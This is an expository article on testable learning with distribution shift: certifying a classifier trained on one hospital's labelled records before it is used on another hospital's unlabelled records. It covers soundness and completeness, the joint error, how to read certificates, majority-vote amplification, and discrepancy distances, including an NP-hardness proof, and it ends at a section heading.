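# Testable learning with distribution shift: certifying a classifier on new data before using it

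## The problem and the concepts it uses

Testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, is a framework in computational learning theory for the common situation in which someone trains a classifier on labelled data from one source and wants to use it on unlabelled data from another. The standard example, from Stavropoulos's *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, has two hospitals. Hospital A has patient records with treatment outcomes, and doctors at hospital B, which has only records, must decide whether to rely on a model that A built. A TDS learning algorithm must either return a classifier with a proven bound on its error at B or return none. As motivation, *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) cites several studies in which models for detecting skin cancer or pneumonia generalised badly,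 often because the new data differed from the training data.

### Why the obvious checks fail

Hospital A's analysts would normally set some labelled records aside, train the model on the rest, and measure its error rate on the held-out records. That rate estimates the model's error on any population with the same mix of patients as A. Suppose that 1% of A's patients are over 80, and that the model is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else. The held-out error at A will be near 1%. If half of hospital B's patients are over 80, the same model will be wrong about half of B's patients, even though the relation between record and outcome is identical at the two hospitals. A larger held-out set from A would give a more precise estimate of the error at A, but would not show the error at B. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar medical example,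 in which a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because its training data contained none.

B cannot measure the error itself, because the error is the share of patients for whom prediction and outcome differ, and B has only the predictions. More unlabelled records would not help. Suppose A has no patients over 80, half of B's patients are over 80, and two candidate labelling rules agree on everyone up to 80 but disagree on everyone above. Both rules fit A's labelled records perfectly, and B's unlabelled records look the same whichever rule is true. Whatever a model predicts for a patient over 80, the prediction is wrong under one of the two rules. The model's two possible error rates at B therefore add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more, and B cannot determine which one applies, however much computing time it uses.

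B's records, though unlabelled, show what B's patients are like. In the example, half of them fall in a region where A's labels don't determine the correct label, and an algorithm that detects this can decline to certify the model. How much A's labels determine depends on which rules we consider possible. Suppose we knew that the true rule was a single age threshold, with everyone above it labelled positive, and A's data placed that threshold at 65. We would then know that every patient over 80 is positive, although A had never treated one. A certificate for B therefore depends on A's labels, B's records, and an assumption about the rule.

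### Distributions, errors and the two settings

A record is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the dimension. Its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, for example $+1$ if the patient is readmitted within a month and $-1$ if not. A labelled distribution assigns a probability to every pair of record and label, and its marginal is the distribution of the records alone. If a record's only entry is whether the patient smokes, A's labelled distribution might be 6% smokers who are readmitted, 24% smokers who are not, 7% non-smokers who are readmitted, and 63% non-smokers who are not. The marginal is then 30% smokers and 70% non-smokers. $D$ is the training marginal (A's), and $D'$ is the test marginal (B's).

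A concept class is a set of classifiers assumed to contain the true or best labelling rule, such as all rules of the form "positive above age $t$". The training error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a patient drawn at random from A, and the test error is the same probability for a patient drawn from B. Almost every theorem in the field uses two small numbers, where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the whole procedure fails.

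In the realizable setting, one classifier $f^*$ in the class labels both hospitals' patients without error. This assumes that the class is rich enough and that the rule does not change between A and B. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss the detection of illegal images, an application where the second assumption is plausible. US law defines such an image by its content alone, so the rule is the same for any set of images as long as the law does not change. The assumption is less plausible for readmission, because if B discharges patients earlier than A does, identical records from the two hospitals can carry different labels.

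The agnostic setting does not require any classifier in the class to be free of error. In the smoking example, a classifier can use only one fact, so there are four possible rules. Predicting that nobody returns is wrong for 13% of A's patients, and the other three rules are wrong for 31%, 69% and 87%. The smallest training error of any classifier in the class is called opt, which here is 0.13. With no shift between training and use, an agnostic learner must return a classifier with error at most opt $+\,\epsilon$. With a shift, opt is not enough to judge a classifier by, because A's best rule may do poorly at B. The joint error $\lambda$, defined in the next section, accounts for both hospitals. Ordinary learning with error-free labels and no shift is usually called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

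The sample complexity of a task is the number of records an algorithm needs to meet its guarantee. When computing time is unlimited, this number depends largely on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for the age thresholds above and $d+1$ for linear rules in $d$ dimensions.

Statistical query (SQ) algorithms learn about data only through approximate averages. The algorithm submits a bounded function of a record and its label, and receives the function's mean to within a fixed tolerance. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that SQ algorithms include gradient descent and methods based on moments, so a lower bound for SQ algorithms is good evidence that a problem is hard, though it doesn't prove that the problem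 is hard for every algorithm.

### The classes of classifiers

Most results concern one of eight classes.

| Class | When the label is +1 | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | A weighted sum of the coordinates reaches a threshold | A risk score with a cut-off |
| Intersection of $k$ halfspaces | All $k$ halfspaces give +1 | Eligibility for a drug that requires several scores to pass |
| Decision tree of size $s$ | Questions about single coordinates lead to one of $s$ leaves, and that leaf carries +1 | A triage flowchart |
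| Monotone function | Any rule in which raising a coordinate never turns +1 into −1 | One more risk factor never moves a patient out of the high-risk group |
| Convex set | The point lies in a region that contains the whole segment between any two of its points | A joint normal range for several measurements |
| Constant-depth circuit (AC0) | A network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers outputs "true" | "Fever and cough, or a positive swab" |
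| Polynomial threshold function of degree $q$ | A polynomial of degree $q$ in the coordinates is at least zero | Blood pressure too high or too low (degree 2) |
| Parity | The product of a chosen set of ±1 coordinates is +1 | No natural clinical case; flipping any chosen coordinate flips the label |

A halfspace is a function $x \mapsto \mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x-\tau)$, where $w$ is a weight vector of length 1 and $\tau$ is the threshold. It is homogeneous if $\tau=0$, which means the separating hyperplane passes through the origin. The threshold matters a great deal because it determines how many examples of each label a sample is likely to contain. A homogeneous halfspace splits Gaussian data evenly, so A's sample contains plenty of both labels. With $\tau=3$, only about 0.13% of patients are positive, so a thousand records contain one or two positives, hardly enough to determine the direction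 of $w$.

Some of these classes contain others. A halfspace is a polynomial threshold function of degree 1, and an intersection of halfspaces is a convex set, but some convex sets, such as a ball, are not intersections of finitely many halfspaces. Parities are included because they show a large gap between realizable TDS learning and agnostic learning. Klivans and colleagues note that TDS learning of parities in the realizable setting takes time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ under any training marginal, whereas researchers believe that agnostic learning of parities needs nearly exponential time even when the inputs are uniform.

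### The usual training marginals

Three assumptions about $D$ recur. Under the standard Gaussian, the coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the uniform distribution on the hypercube $\{\pm1\}^d$, each coordinate is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, which suits records of yes-or-no entries. An isotropic log-concave distribution has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and the logarithm of its density is concave, so it has a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. Examples include the standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled ball. A population in two well-separated clusters is not log-concave.

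Real hospital records satisfy none of these exactly. Correlated measurements are easier to handle than skewed quantities such as length of stay, because a change of coordinates turns any Gaussian with known mean and covariance into the standard one.

Theorists make the assumptions because very little is feasible without them. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, recall that no finite number of samples suffices to learn convex sets agnostically if the distribution of inputs is arbitrary. For halfspaces, decades of work have produced no agnostic algorithm that beats exponential time for arbitrary input distributions, but a far faster one exists when the inputs are Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, conclude that efficient TDS learning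 also requires assumptions on the training distribution, even for halfspaces, given standard beliefs about which learning problems are hard. TDS learning makes assumptions about $D$ but none about $D'$. This suits a hospital that can study its own patients at length but knows little about another hospital's.

### How to read a run-time

Many of the algorithms run in time $d^{O(k)}$ for some degree $k$ because they handle every monomial of degree at most $k$. A monomial is a product of coordinates with repetition allowed, such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_3^2x_7$. There are $\binom{d+k}{k}$ monomials of degree at most $k$, counting the constant. For records with $d=100$ entries, that makes 5,151 monomials at $k=2$, 4,598,126 at $k=4$, and about 1.7 billion at $k=6$. At eight bytes per number, one patient's expanded record takes up 37 megabytes at degree 4 and nearly 14 gigabytes at degree 6. For most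 hospitals, the computation is routine at degree 2, demanding at degree 4, and infeasible at degree 6.

$O(\cdot)$ marks an upper bound up to a constant factor, $\Omega(\cdot)$ a lower bound, and $\Theta(\cdot)$ both. A tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted as well. Such omissions are serious in an exponent, but the formulas can still be compared. For general halfspaces under a Gaussian training marginal, Klivans and colleagues obtain $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ in the realizable setting and $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ in the agnostic one. With $d=100$, $\epsilon=0.1$, natural logarithms and every hidden constant set to 1, the first formula gives about 40,000 steps and the second gives $10^{200}$. Exponential bounds can also differ greatly from one another. At $d=100$, $2^{\sqrt d}$ is 1,024, while $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$.

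"Efficient" in this literature often means polynomial in $d$ for fixed $\epsilon$, so even $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ counts as efficient. A bound polynomial in every parameter is much better, but it can still be large. For homogeneous halfspaces in the agnostic setting, the guarantee for the test that Klivans and colleagues use holds once the test has a constant times $d^4/(\epsilon^2\delta)$ unlabelled records. With 100 entries per record and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, that is at least a hundred billion patients. The proof needs that many, but nobody claims that the test does in practice. A theorem of this kind may therefore not be a procedure that B could follow exactly as stated.

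### How the framework came about

The two-hospital problem was first studied as domain adaptation. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues asked when a classifier from a source domain can be used in a target domain with a different distribution (*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*). Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced the discrepancy distance between distributions in *Domain Adaptation* (2009). *A theory of learning from different domains*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009, in print 2010), gave a longer account. These bounds on the test error depend on distances that nobody knew how to compute efficiently. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed PQ learning, in which the classifier may abstain on individual patients. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced testable agnostic learning in 2022 for the case without shift. Their algorithm checks whether the data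 meet the assumption on which its guarantee depends, and other researchers soon extended the method to intersections of halfspaces and to more distributions. Klivans and colleagues applied the idea of a learner that may refuse to two distributions instead of one. They posted the first paper on TDS learning in November 2023 and published it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2024.

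## What the learner must guarantee

Given labelled records from hospital A and unlabelled ones from hospital B, a TDS learner either rejects, or accepts and returns a classifier $\hat f$. The definition by Klivans and colleagues starts from a concept class $\mathcal C$, a training marginal $D$, the numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, and a function $\psi$ that turns the joint error $\lambda$ into an error bound. An algorithm is a TDS learner for $\mathcal C$ under $D$ if it meets two conditions for every labelled training distribution with marginal $D$ and every labelled test distribution:

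- *Soundness.* With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the two samples, this holds: if the learner accepts, the test error of $\hat f$ is at most $\psi(\lambda)+\epsilon$.
- *Completeness.* If $D'=D$, the learner accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the two samples.

Either condition is trivial without the other. An algorithm that always rejects is sound, and one that always accepts is complete.

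The definition promises nothing if A's records do not follow $D$, but B's may follow any distribution, even one that an adversary chose.

### The joint error

Write $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)$ and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f)$ for the training and test error of a classifier $f$. The joint error is

$$\lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal C}\big(\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f)+\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f)\big),$$

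and $f^*$ is the classifier that attains the minimum. In the realizable setting $\lambda=0$ and $\psi(0)=0$, so the bound on the test error is simply $\epsilon$.

The smoking example from the previous section has only four rules, so $\lambda$ is easy to compute. Suppose 40% of B's patients are smokers who return, 10% are smokers who do not, 2% are non-smokers who return and 48% are non-smokers who do not.

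| Rule | Error at A | Error at B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody returns | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Smokers return | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Non-smokers return | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.57 |
| Everyone returns | 0.87 | 0.58 | 1.45 |

Here $\lambda=0.43$, and $f^*$ is the rule that smokers return, although A's best rule is that nobody does. A common bound, which Stavropoulos uses to state the standard agnostic definition, is $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$. In this example it is $0.56+\epsilon$, which is higher than the error rate of a coin toss. A learner could therefore accept, return a classifier that is wrong for half of B's patients, and still be sound.

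The bound can also be loose when little has gone wrong. If half of B's patients smoke but smokers and non-smokers return at the same rates as at A (20% and 10%), predicting that nobody returns is wrong for 15% of B's patients. Then $\lambda=0.13+0.15=0.28$, and the bound is $0.41+\epsilon$. Even with no shift, $\lambda$ is twice opt, so the bound becomes $3\,\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$, as Stavropoulos points out. In the example, that is $0.39+\epsilon$, while an ordinary agnostic learner guarantees $0.13+\epsilon$. Sharper benchmarks exist, but some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable.

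B cannot compute $\lambda$, because one of its two terms depends on B's labels. But B can bound it from below, because every classifier in the class has training error at least opt. This gives $\lambda\ge\mathrm{opt}$, and A's labelled records give an estimate of opt. If opt is 0.2, the bound $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ is at least 0.4, so B knows before running anything that the certificate will be weak. A small opt is less informative, since $\lambda$ may still be large if the relation between record and outcome differs at B. In the agnostic setting, therefore, a certificate bounds the error at B in terms of $\lambda$, and someone has to judge the size of $\lambda$ on medical grounds.

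### Same patients, harmless shift, harmful shift

When $D'=D$, the learner must accept with probability at least $1-\delta$, and soundness also applies. With $\delta=0.01$, it therefore accepts and returns a classifier within the bound at least 98% of the time. This means a TDS learner also solves the ordinary learning problem, because an analyst at A can remove the labels from some of A's own records and use them in place of B's. Completeness depends only on the inputs, so if B's patients look exactly like A's but every outcome is reversed, the learner must still accept. No test on unlabelled records could detect the reversal, and the learner stays sound only because $\lambda$ is then very large.

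When $D'$ differs from $D$ in a way that does no harm, the learner may accept or reject. In the age-threshold example from the previous section, suppose A's labels place the threshold at 65 and A has no patients over 80. If all of B's patients are over 80, the two hospitals' patients have no ages in common, but every threshold near 65 still labels all of B's patients correctly. Accepting is therefore sound, and rejecting also satisfies the definition because completeness applies only when $D'=D$.

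This freedom to reject matters in practice because a learner may reject even when the shift is harmless. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the first TDS algorithms based on moments may reject B's whole population after a tiny shift. They measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any one set of records. If the labelling rule is the same at both hospitals and this distance is 0.001, no classifier's error can rise by more than 0.001 from A to B, which is negligible when $\epsilon=0.1$. But if one record in 10,000 has a mistyped entry of 1,000 in a coordinate that normally has variance 1, the average square of that coordinate rises by about 100, and a test that compares averages of squares will reject. Some learners guarantee acceptance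 in more cases than completeness requires. Klivans and colleagues note that their algorithm for homogeneous halfspaces can accept whenever $D'$ is isotropic log-concave, even if it differs from $D$, which makes the algorithm an early example of a universal TDS learner.

If a shift is harmful, meaning that the learner would return a classifier that breaks the bound, the learner must reject except with small probability. The two labelling rules from earlier disagree only on patients over 80, who make up half of B's population and none of A's. Suppose the class contains both rules, in the realizable setting with $\epsilon=0.1$. The learner's input has the same distribution whichever rule is true, and any classifier it returns is wrong for at least 25% of B's patients under one of the rules. Soundness limits the probability of returning a classifier that breaks the bound to $\delta$ under each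 rule, so the learner can accept with probability at most $2\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, it must reject at least 98% of the time.

The shift is more extreme in the threshold example, where none of B's patients resemble A's, than in the two-rule example. Yet a certificate is possible only in the threshold example, because the two examples have different concept classes. Acceptance certifies that one classifier has low error, under one assumption about the true rule. It is not evidence that B's patients resemble A's, and B cannot reuse it for a different model or a richer class.

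A rejection is evidence that the two populations differ, because the learner rejects with probability at most $\delta$ when $D'=D$, as in a statistical test at level $\delta$. It doesn't show that A's model would do badly at B. It also doesn't identify which patients are unfamiliar, because a TDS learner accepts or rejects B's population as a whole, whereas a PQ learner abstains patient by patient.

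### How to read a certificate

The error $\epsilon$ in a certificate is a share of patients, while the failure probability $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails because of which samples A and B happened to collect. In the realizable setting, a valid certificate with $\epsilon=0.1$ still allows the classifier to be wrong for one patient in ten, and those patients may all be on the same ward.

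The condition "if the learner accepts, the error is small" holds automatically whenever the learner rejects, so it fails only when the learner accepts *and* the classifier breaks the error bound. Soundness with $\delta=0.01$ limits the probability of that combination to 1%. It doesn't limit the probability that the classifier is bad given that the learner has accepted. Suppose that B's population is harmful and that the learner accepts it 1% of the time, with a bad classifier every time. The learner still meets the definition with $\delta=0.01$, even though every certificate it issues for B is false.

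The share of certificates that are false across many hospitals therefore depends on how common harmful shifts are. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run such a learner, and it accepts 1% of the time on harmful populations and 99% of the time, with good classifiers, on populations identical to A's. If 900 hospitals have harmful populations and the other 100 match A, the hospitals receive 108 certificates on average, 9 of them false. If 990 have harmful populations and 10 match A, they receive about 20 on average, and half are false.

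There is a bound on the conditional probability, but it involves how often the learner accepts:

$$\Pr[\text{bound broken}\mid\text{accept}]\le\frac{\delta}{\Pr[\text{accept}]}.$$

If $\delta=0.01$ and the learner accepts B's population at least half the time, at most 2% of its acceptances are bad. B cannot determine the acceptance probability from one run, but can estimate it by running the learner repeatedly on fresh samples and counting both acceptances and rejections.

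Rerunning the learner until it accepts, and discarding the rejections, raises the chance of accepting a harmful population. With $\delta=0.05$, such a population may pass up to 5% of the time. Over 20 independent tries, the chance that it passes at least once can reach $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the tries share data, they are not independent, and the general bound is the sum of the 20 failure probabilities. That sum is 100%, so it provides no guarantee. An analyst who knows in advance that there will be up to 20 tries can set $\delta=0.0025$ for each, which keeps the total at or below 5%. The same applies to trying 20 concept classes, or 20 ways of preparing the records, and reporting only the one that passed.

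### Raising the success probability

Several of the algorithms come with a fixed failure probability, such as 0.1 or 0.01, and a hospital may want a smaller one. In ordinary agnostic learning, one can lower it by running the learner several times, measuring each classifier's error on fresh labelled records, and keeping the best. This comparison can't be done at B, which has no labels, and choosing the classifier that does best at A could select one that fails at B.

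Klivans and colleagues solve the problem with a vote. They start with a TDS learner whose failure probability is at most 0.1 and run it $T$ times on fresh samples, where $T$ is a constant times $\log(1/(\epsilon\delta))$. The new learner rejects if most runs reject. Otherwise, it accepts and returns the classifier that gives each patient the majority label among the first $T/2$ classifiers from accepting runs. The new learner has failure probability $\delta$, but its error bound is four times as large, $4\psi(\lambda)+4\epsilon$.

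The factor of four comes from splitting B's patients into two groups. Let $\eta=\psi(\lambda)+\epsilon$, and call a classifier good if it mislabels at most a share $\eta$ of B's patients. Call a patient hard if a randomly drawn good classifier mislabels them with probability above 1/3. Good classifiers mislabel a share of at most $\eta$ on average, so at most a share $3\eta$ of patients are hard, and the bound counts all of them as errors. For any other patient, a run's classifier is good with probability at least 0.9 and then right with probability at least 2/3, so it is right with probability at least 0.6. A majority of many independent classifiers, each right with probability at least 0.6, is almost never wrong. With $T$ large enough, the vote mislabels more than a further share $\eta$ of the patients with probability at most $\delta$, so its total error is at most $4\eta$ with probability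 at least $1-\delta$.

One step in this proof wrongly assumes that a classifier from an accepting run is good with probability 0.9. Soundness only guarantees that a run accepts with a bad classifier at most 10% of the time, so if runs accept half the time, one accepted classifier in five may be bad. The result still holds with a larger constant in $T$. If each run accepts with probability at least 0.45, an accepted classifier is good with probability at least $1-0.1/0.45$, about 0.78, and right on a patient who is not hard with probability at least 0.52, still more than half. If each run accepts less often than that, most of a large number of runs will almost certainly reject. In a 2026 paper, Klivans and colleagues use the same vote with a much wider margin. They start from a learner with failure probability 0.01, estimate how often it accepts, and take the vote only if the estimate is at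 least 95%.

Unlike rerunning until acceptance, the majority vote is safe because it counts rejections. A harmful population that passes 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing in most of them.

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, a standard tail bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 350 accepting runs even if each classifier is right with probability 0.6, and every run needs new records from both hospitals. In the realizable setting, B can cancel the factor of four by running the original learner with $\epsilon/4$. In the agnostic setting, this works only for the $\epsilon$ part. The term $4\psi(\lambda)$ remains because no choice of parameters changes how well a single rule fits both hospitals.

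### The difference from testable agnostic learning

Testable agnostic learning, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's framework for the case without shift, addresses a different risk, which is that the data may not follow the distribution the learner assumes. Here there is only one hospital, and its analysts have labelled records from the population on which they will use the classifier. They also have a fast agnostic learner, but its guarantee holds only if those records are, for example, Gaussian. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a short form of the definition, which the table sets beside the one for TDS learning.

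| | Testable agnostic learning | TDS learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled records | From the population where the classifier will be used | From A only |
| Must accept when | The marginal is the assumed $D$ | $D'=D$ |
| Error bound on acceptance | $\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$ | $\psi(\lambda)+\epsilon$ |
| Realizable setting | Trivial | Can be hard |

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's own version has a separate tester and learner, and its guarantee applies to the population rather than to a single run. If the tester accepts a population with probability at least 1/4, the learner must succeed on that population with high probability.

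The realizable setting is trivial for one hospital because its analysts can run the learner, measure the classifier's error on fresh labelled records, and accept if it is low. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan explain why this check fails once labels are noisy. Suppose that $\epsilon=0.01$ and the measured error is 0.25. The class may contain a nearly perfect classifier that the learner missed because the records were not Gaussian, in which case the analysts should reject. Or the records may be Gaussian and the best classifier in the class may have an error of 0.24, in which case they must accept. The analysts cannot tell these cases apart from the measured error alone.

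With two hospitals, the check fails even when the labels have no noise, because fresh labelled records from A measure only the error at A. *Relatively Smart* (2026), a paper on learning guarantees tailored to each distribution, accordingly describes testable learning as trivial in the realizable case, with distribution shift as the notable exception.

The two frameworks also differ when the guarantee must hold for every possible $D$. With one hospital, no assumption is left to test, so testable agnostic learning is the same problem as agnostic learning. With two hospitals, the learner must still check whether B's patients differ from A's.

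A hospital may be unsure both whether A's records satisfy the assumption on $D$ and whether B's records resemble A's. For homogeneous halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues remark that the learner can combine the two kinds of test by checking A's records first and then B's. They say it accepts with high probability when A's marginal is isotropic and strongly log-concave (stricter than log-concave, but still met by the Gaussian) and B's is isotropic log-concave. They left the formal statement to later work.

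## Choosing a distance between training and test data

B's analysts have to compare their records with A's, and what they can certify depends on how they measure the difference. The usual measures are total variation distance, discrepancy and localized discrepancy. Each compares the share of patients in a group at A with the share at B, and takes the largest gap over a set of groups. The three measures use different sets. If the set is too large, the distance is large even for harmless shifts, and estimating it takes too many records or too much computing time, but if the set is too small, a small distance no longer limits the error at B.

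### Total variation distance

For total variation distance, every possible group counts:

$$d_{TV}(D,D')=\sup_{S}\,\big|D'(S)-D(S)\big|,$$

where $D(S)$ is the share of A's patients whose records lie in the set $S$, and sup stands for the largest value. The patients whom a classifier mislabels form one such group, so under a common labelling rule its error rises by at most $d_{TV}$ from A to B. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version, credited to Ben-David and colleagues, for rules that differ. It adds the share of A's patients on whom the two rules disagree. With a training error of 3%, rules that disagree on 5% of A's patients and a total variation distance of 0.1, the test error is at most 18%.

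B would need too many records to establish that the total variation distance is small, even though a small distance would certify any model that A might train, since these bounds hold for every classifier. Suppose that a record has 100 yes-or-no entries, that $D$ is uniform over all $2^{100}$ possible records, and that $D'$ is uniform over a randomly chosen half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, yet as long as no record appears twice, a sample from $D'$ looks just like a sample from $D$, because both are random selections of distinct records. Repeats become likely only when B has about $2^{50}$ records, or $10^{15}$. For records with $d$ entries, the number is about $2^{d/2}$.

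With continuous measurements, no fixed number of records is enough to estimate the total variation distance between $D$ and $D'$. Suppose that B's population consists of a billion patients drawn at random from A's distribution. The distance is 1, because a finite list of points has probability zero under a continuous $D$. If B samples 1,000 of these patients, the chance of a repeat is about 1 in 2,000, and without a repeat nothing in the sample distinguishes $D'$ from $D$. A larger population makes repeats even rarer. The analysts also can't use the distance between the two samples, because exact values almost never recur and that distance is therefore 1 even if both samples come from A.

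The shift in this example is also harmless, because any classifier that A chose in advance has almost the same error on a billion randomly drawn patients as on the distribution they came from. Mansour and colleagues likewise criticize the $l_1$ distance, which is twice the total variation distance, because it can be large even when a classifier transfers well.

### Discrepancy

To bound the error of classifiers from one class, we need far fewer groups. Suppose that a classifier $f^*$ in the class labels every patient correctly. Then another classifier $h$ is wrong about exactly those patients on whom $h$ and $f^*$ disagree. Nobody knows $f^*$, so Mansour and colleagues take the largest change over all pairs in the class:

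$$\mathrm{disc}(D,D')=\sup_{f_1,f_2\in\mathcal C}\Big|\Pr_{D'}[f_1(x)\ne f_2(x)]-\Pr_{D}[f_1(x)\ne f_2(x)]\Big|.$$

Mansour and colleagues trace the idea to a 1996 book by Devroye and others, where it appears as the generalized Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Kifer and others studied it in 2004 as the $d_A$ distance, and Ben-David and colleagues later applied it to domain adaptation. Mansour and colleagues extended it to other measures of error, such as the squared error of a numerical prediction. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that this extended version coincides with the $d_A$ distance when the loss only counts mistakes.

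A small discrepancy limits the test error of every classifier $h$ in the class. Let $f^*$ be the classifier that attains the joint error $\lambda$. If $h$ mislabels a patient at B, then either $h$ disagrees with $f^*$ on that patient or $f^*$ is wrong too, so

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(h)\le\Pr_{D'}[h\ne f^*]+\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f^*).$$

Both $h$ and $f^*$ belong to the class, so their disagreement can grow by at most the discrepancy between A and B:

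$$\Pr_{D'}[h\ne f^*]\le\Pr_{D}[h\ne f^*]+\mathrm{disc}(D,D').$$

Whenever $h$ and $f^*$ disagree on a patient at A, one of them is wrong, which gives

$$\Pr_{D}[h\ne f^*]\le\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(h)+\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f^*).$$

Substituting each inequality into the one before it, and using $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(f^*)+\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(f^*)=\lambda$, we get the standard bound of domain adaptation:

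$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(h)\le\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(h)+\lambda+\mathrm{disc}(D,D').$$

In the smoking example, where smokers make up 30% of A's patients and 50% of B's, the discrepancy is 0.2. The rule that predicts nobody returns has a training error of 0.13, and $\lambda$ is 0.43, so the bound is 0.76, while the rule's true error at B is 0.42. Much of the gap comes from the last inequality, which replaces a disagreement of 0.3 at A with a sum of errors of 0.44.

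Mansour and colleagues derive a different bound that avoids some of this double counting. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the best classifiers in the class for A and for B. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(h)\le\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(g_B)+\Pr_D[h\ne g_A]+\Pr_D[g_A\ne g_B]+\mathrm{disc}(D,D').$$

In the smoking example, this gives $0.12+0+0.3+0.2=0.62$, which is better than 0.76 but far above 0.42. Neither bound is always smaller, and Stavropoulos describes the guarantees from this period as incomparable. Work on TDS learning uses the version with $\lambda$.

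#### Why few records suffice

The groups on which two classifiers disagree form a simple collection if the class itself is simple. For age thresholds, they are the age intervals. When such a collection has a small VC dimension, a moderately large sample gives a good estimate of the share of patients in every group at once. Writing $\hat D$ and $\hat D'$ for the uniform distributions on the two samples, Mansour and colleagues apply the triangle inequality:

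$$\mathrm{disc}(D,D')\le\mathrm{disc}(D,\hat D)+\mathrm{disc}(\hat D,\hat D')+\mathrm{disc}(\hat D',D').$$

The analysts can in principle compute the middle term from their records, and the outer terms shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt m$ with $m$ records from each hospital. For halfspaces, an accuracy of $\epsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ records, ignoring logarithms. With $d=100$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a hidden constant of 1, that is 10,000 records, compared with $10^{15}$ for total variation on yes-or-no records. Identity testing against a class, which comes up again with noisy labels, also relies on the principle that a test only has to detect differences that matter to the class.

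#### Why computing it is hard

For age thresholds, the middle term is easy to compute by sorting all the ages and finding the interval where the two samples' shares differ most. With many dimensions, there are too many classifiers to check one by one. Halfspaces can split 1,000 points in 100 dimensions in more than $10^{139}$ ways, and the discrepancy involves pairs of halfspaces.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the discrepancy even coarsely in the worst case, though efficient algorithms could exist for special cases. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves this for polynomial threshold functions of any constant degree $k$, including halfspaces ($k=1$). Given two finite sets of points, $S$ and $S'$, the algorithm must decide whether the discrepancy between the uniform distributions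 on them is at least $1-\epsilon$ or at most $\epsilon$, and it may give either answer if the discrepancy lies in between. This problem is NP-hard for every constant $0<\epsilon<1/2$.

The proof starts from a theorem of Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket about learning with noisy labels. They showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish finite sets of labelled points where some halfspace labels at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the points correctly from those where no polynomial threshold function of degree $2k$ labels more than a fraction $1/2+\epsilon$ correctly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this into a question about discrepancy by putting the positive points in one set, $S^+$, and the negative points in another, $S^-$. They can assume that the sets are about equal in size, because otherwise a constant classifier would label more than a fraction $1/2+\epsilon$ of the points correctly.

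If a halfspace $h$ labels nearly all the points correctly, it disagrees with the halfspace that always outputs $-1$ on nearly all of $S^+$ and almost none of $S^-$, because the two disagree wherever $h$ outputs $+1$. The discrepancy is therefore close to 1, and the proof shows that it is at least $1-8\epsilon$.

Now suppose instead that the discrepancy is above $8\epsilon$. Then there are two polynomial threshold functions of degree $k$ whose rates of disagreement on the two sets differ by more than $8\epsilon$. If they disagree more often on $S^+$, reversing all the labels of one function makes $S^-$ the set with more disagreement. The product of the two functions is $-1$ where they disagree and $+1$ where they agree, and it is a polynomial threshold function of degree $2k$. For small $\epsilon$, it labels more than a share $1/2+\epsilon$ of the points correctly. So if no polynomial threshold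 function of degree $2k$ is that accurate, the discrepancy must be at most $8\epsilon$. An efficient algorithm for telling large discrepancies from small ones would therefore solve the noisy learning problem.

The theorem concerns worst-case pairs of sets, with no assumption on either. It doesn't show that the task is hard when, for example, $D$ is Gaussian, which is a common assumption in work on TDS learning. A TDS learner also has an easier task than computing the discrepancy, since it is allowed to reject harmless shifts.

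#### Reducing the discrepancy by reweighting

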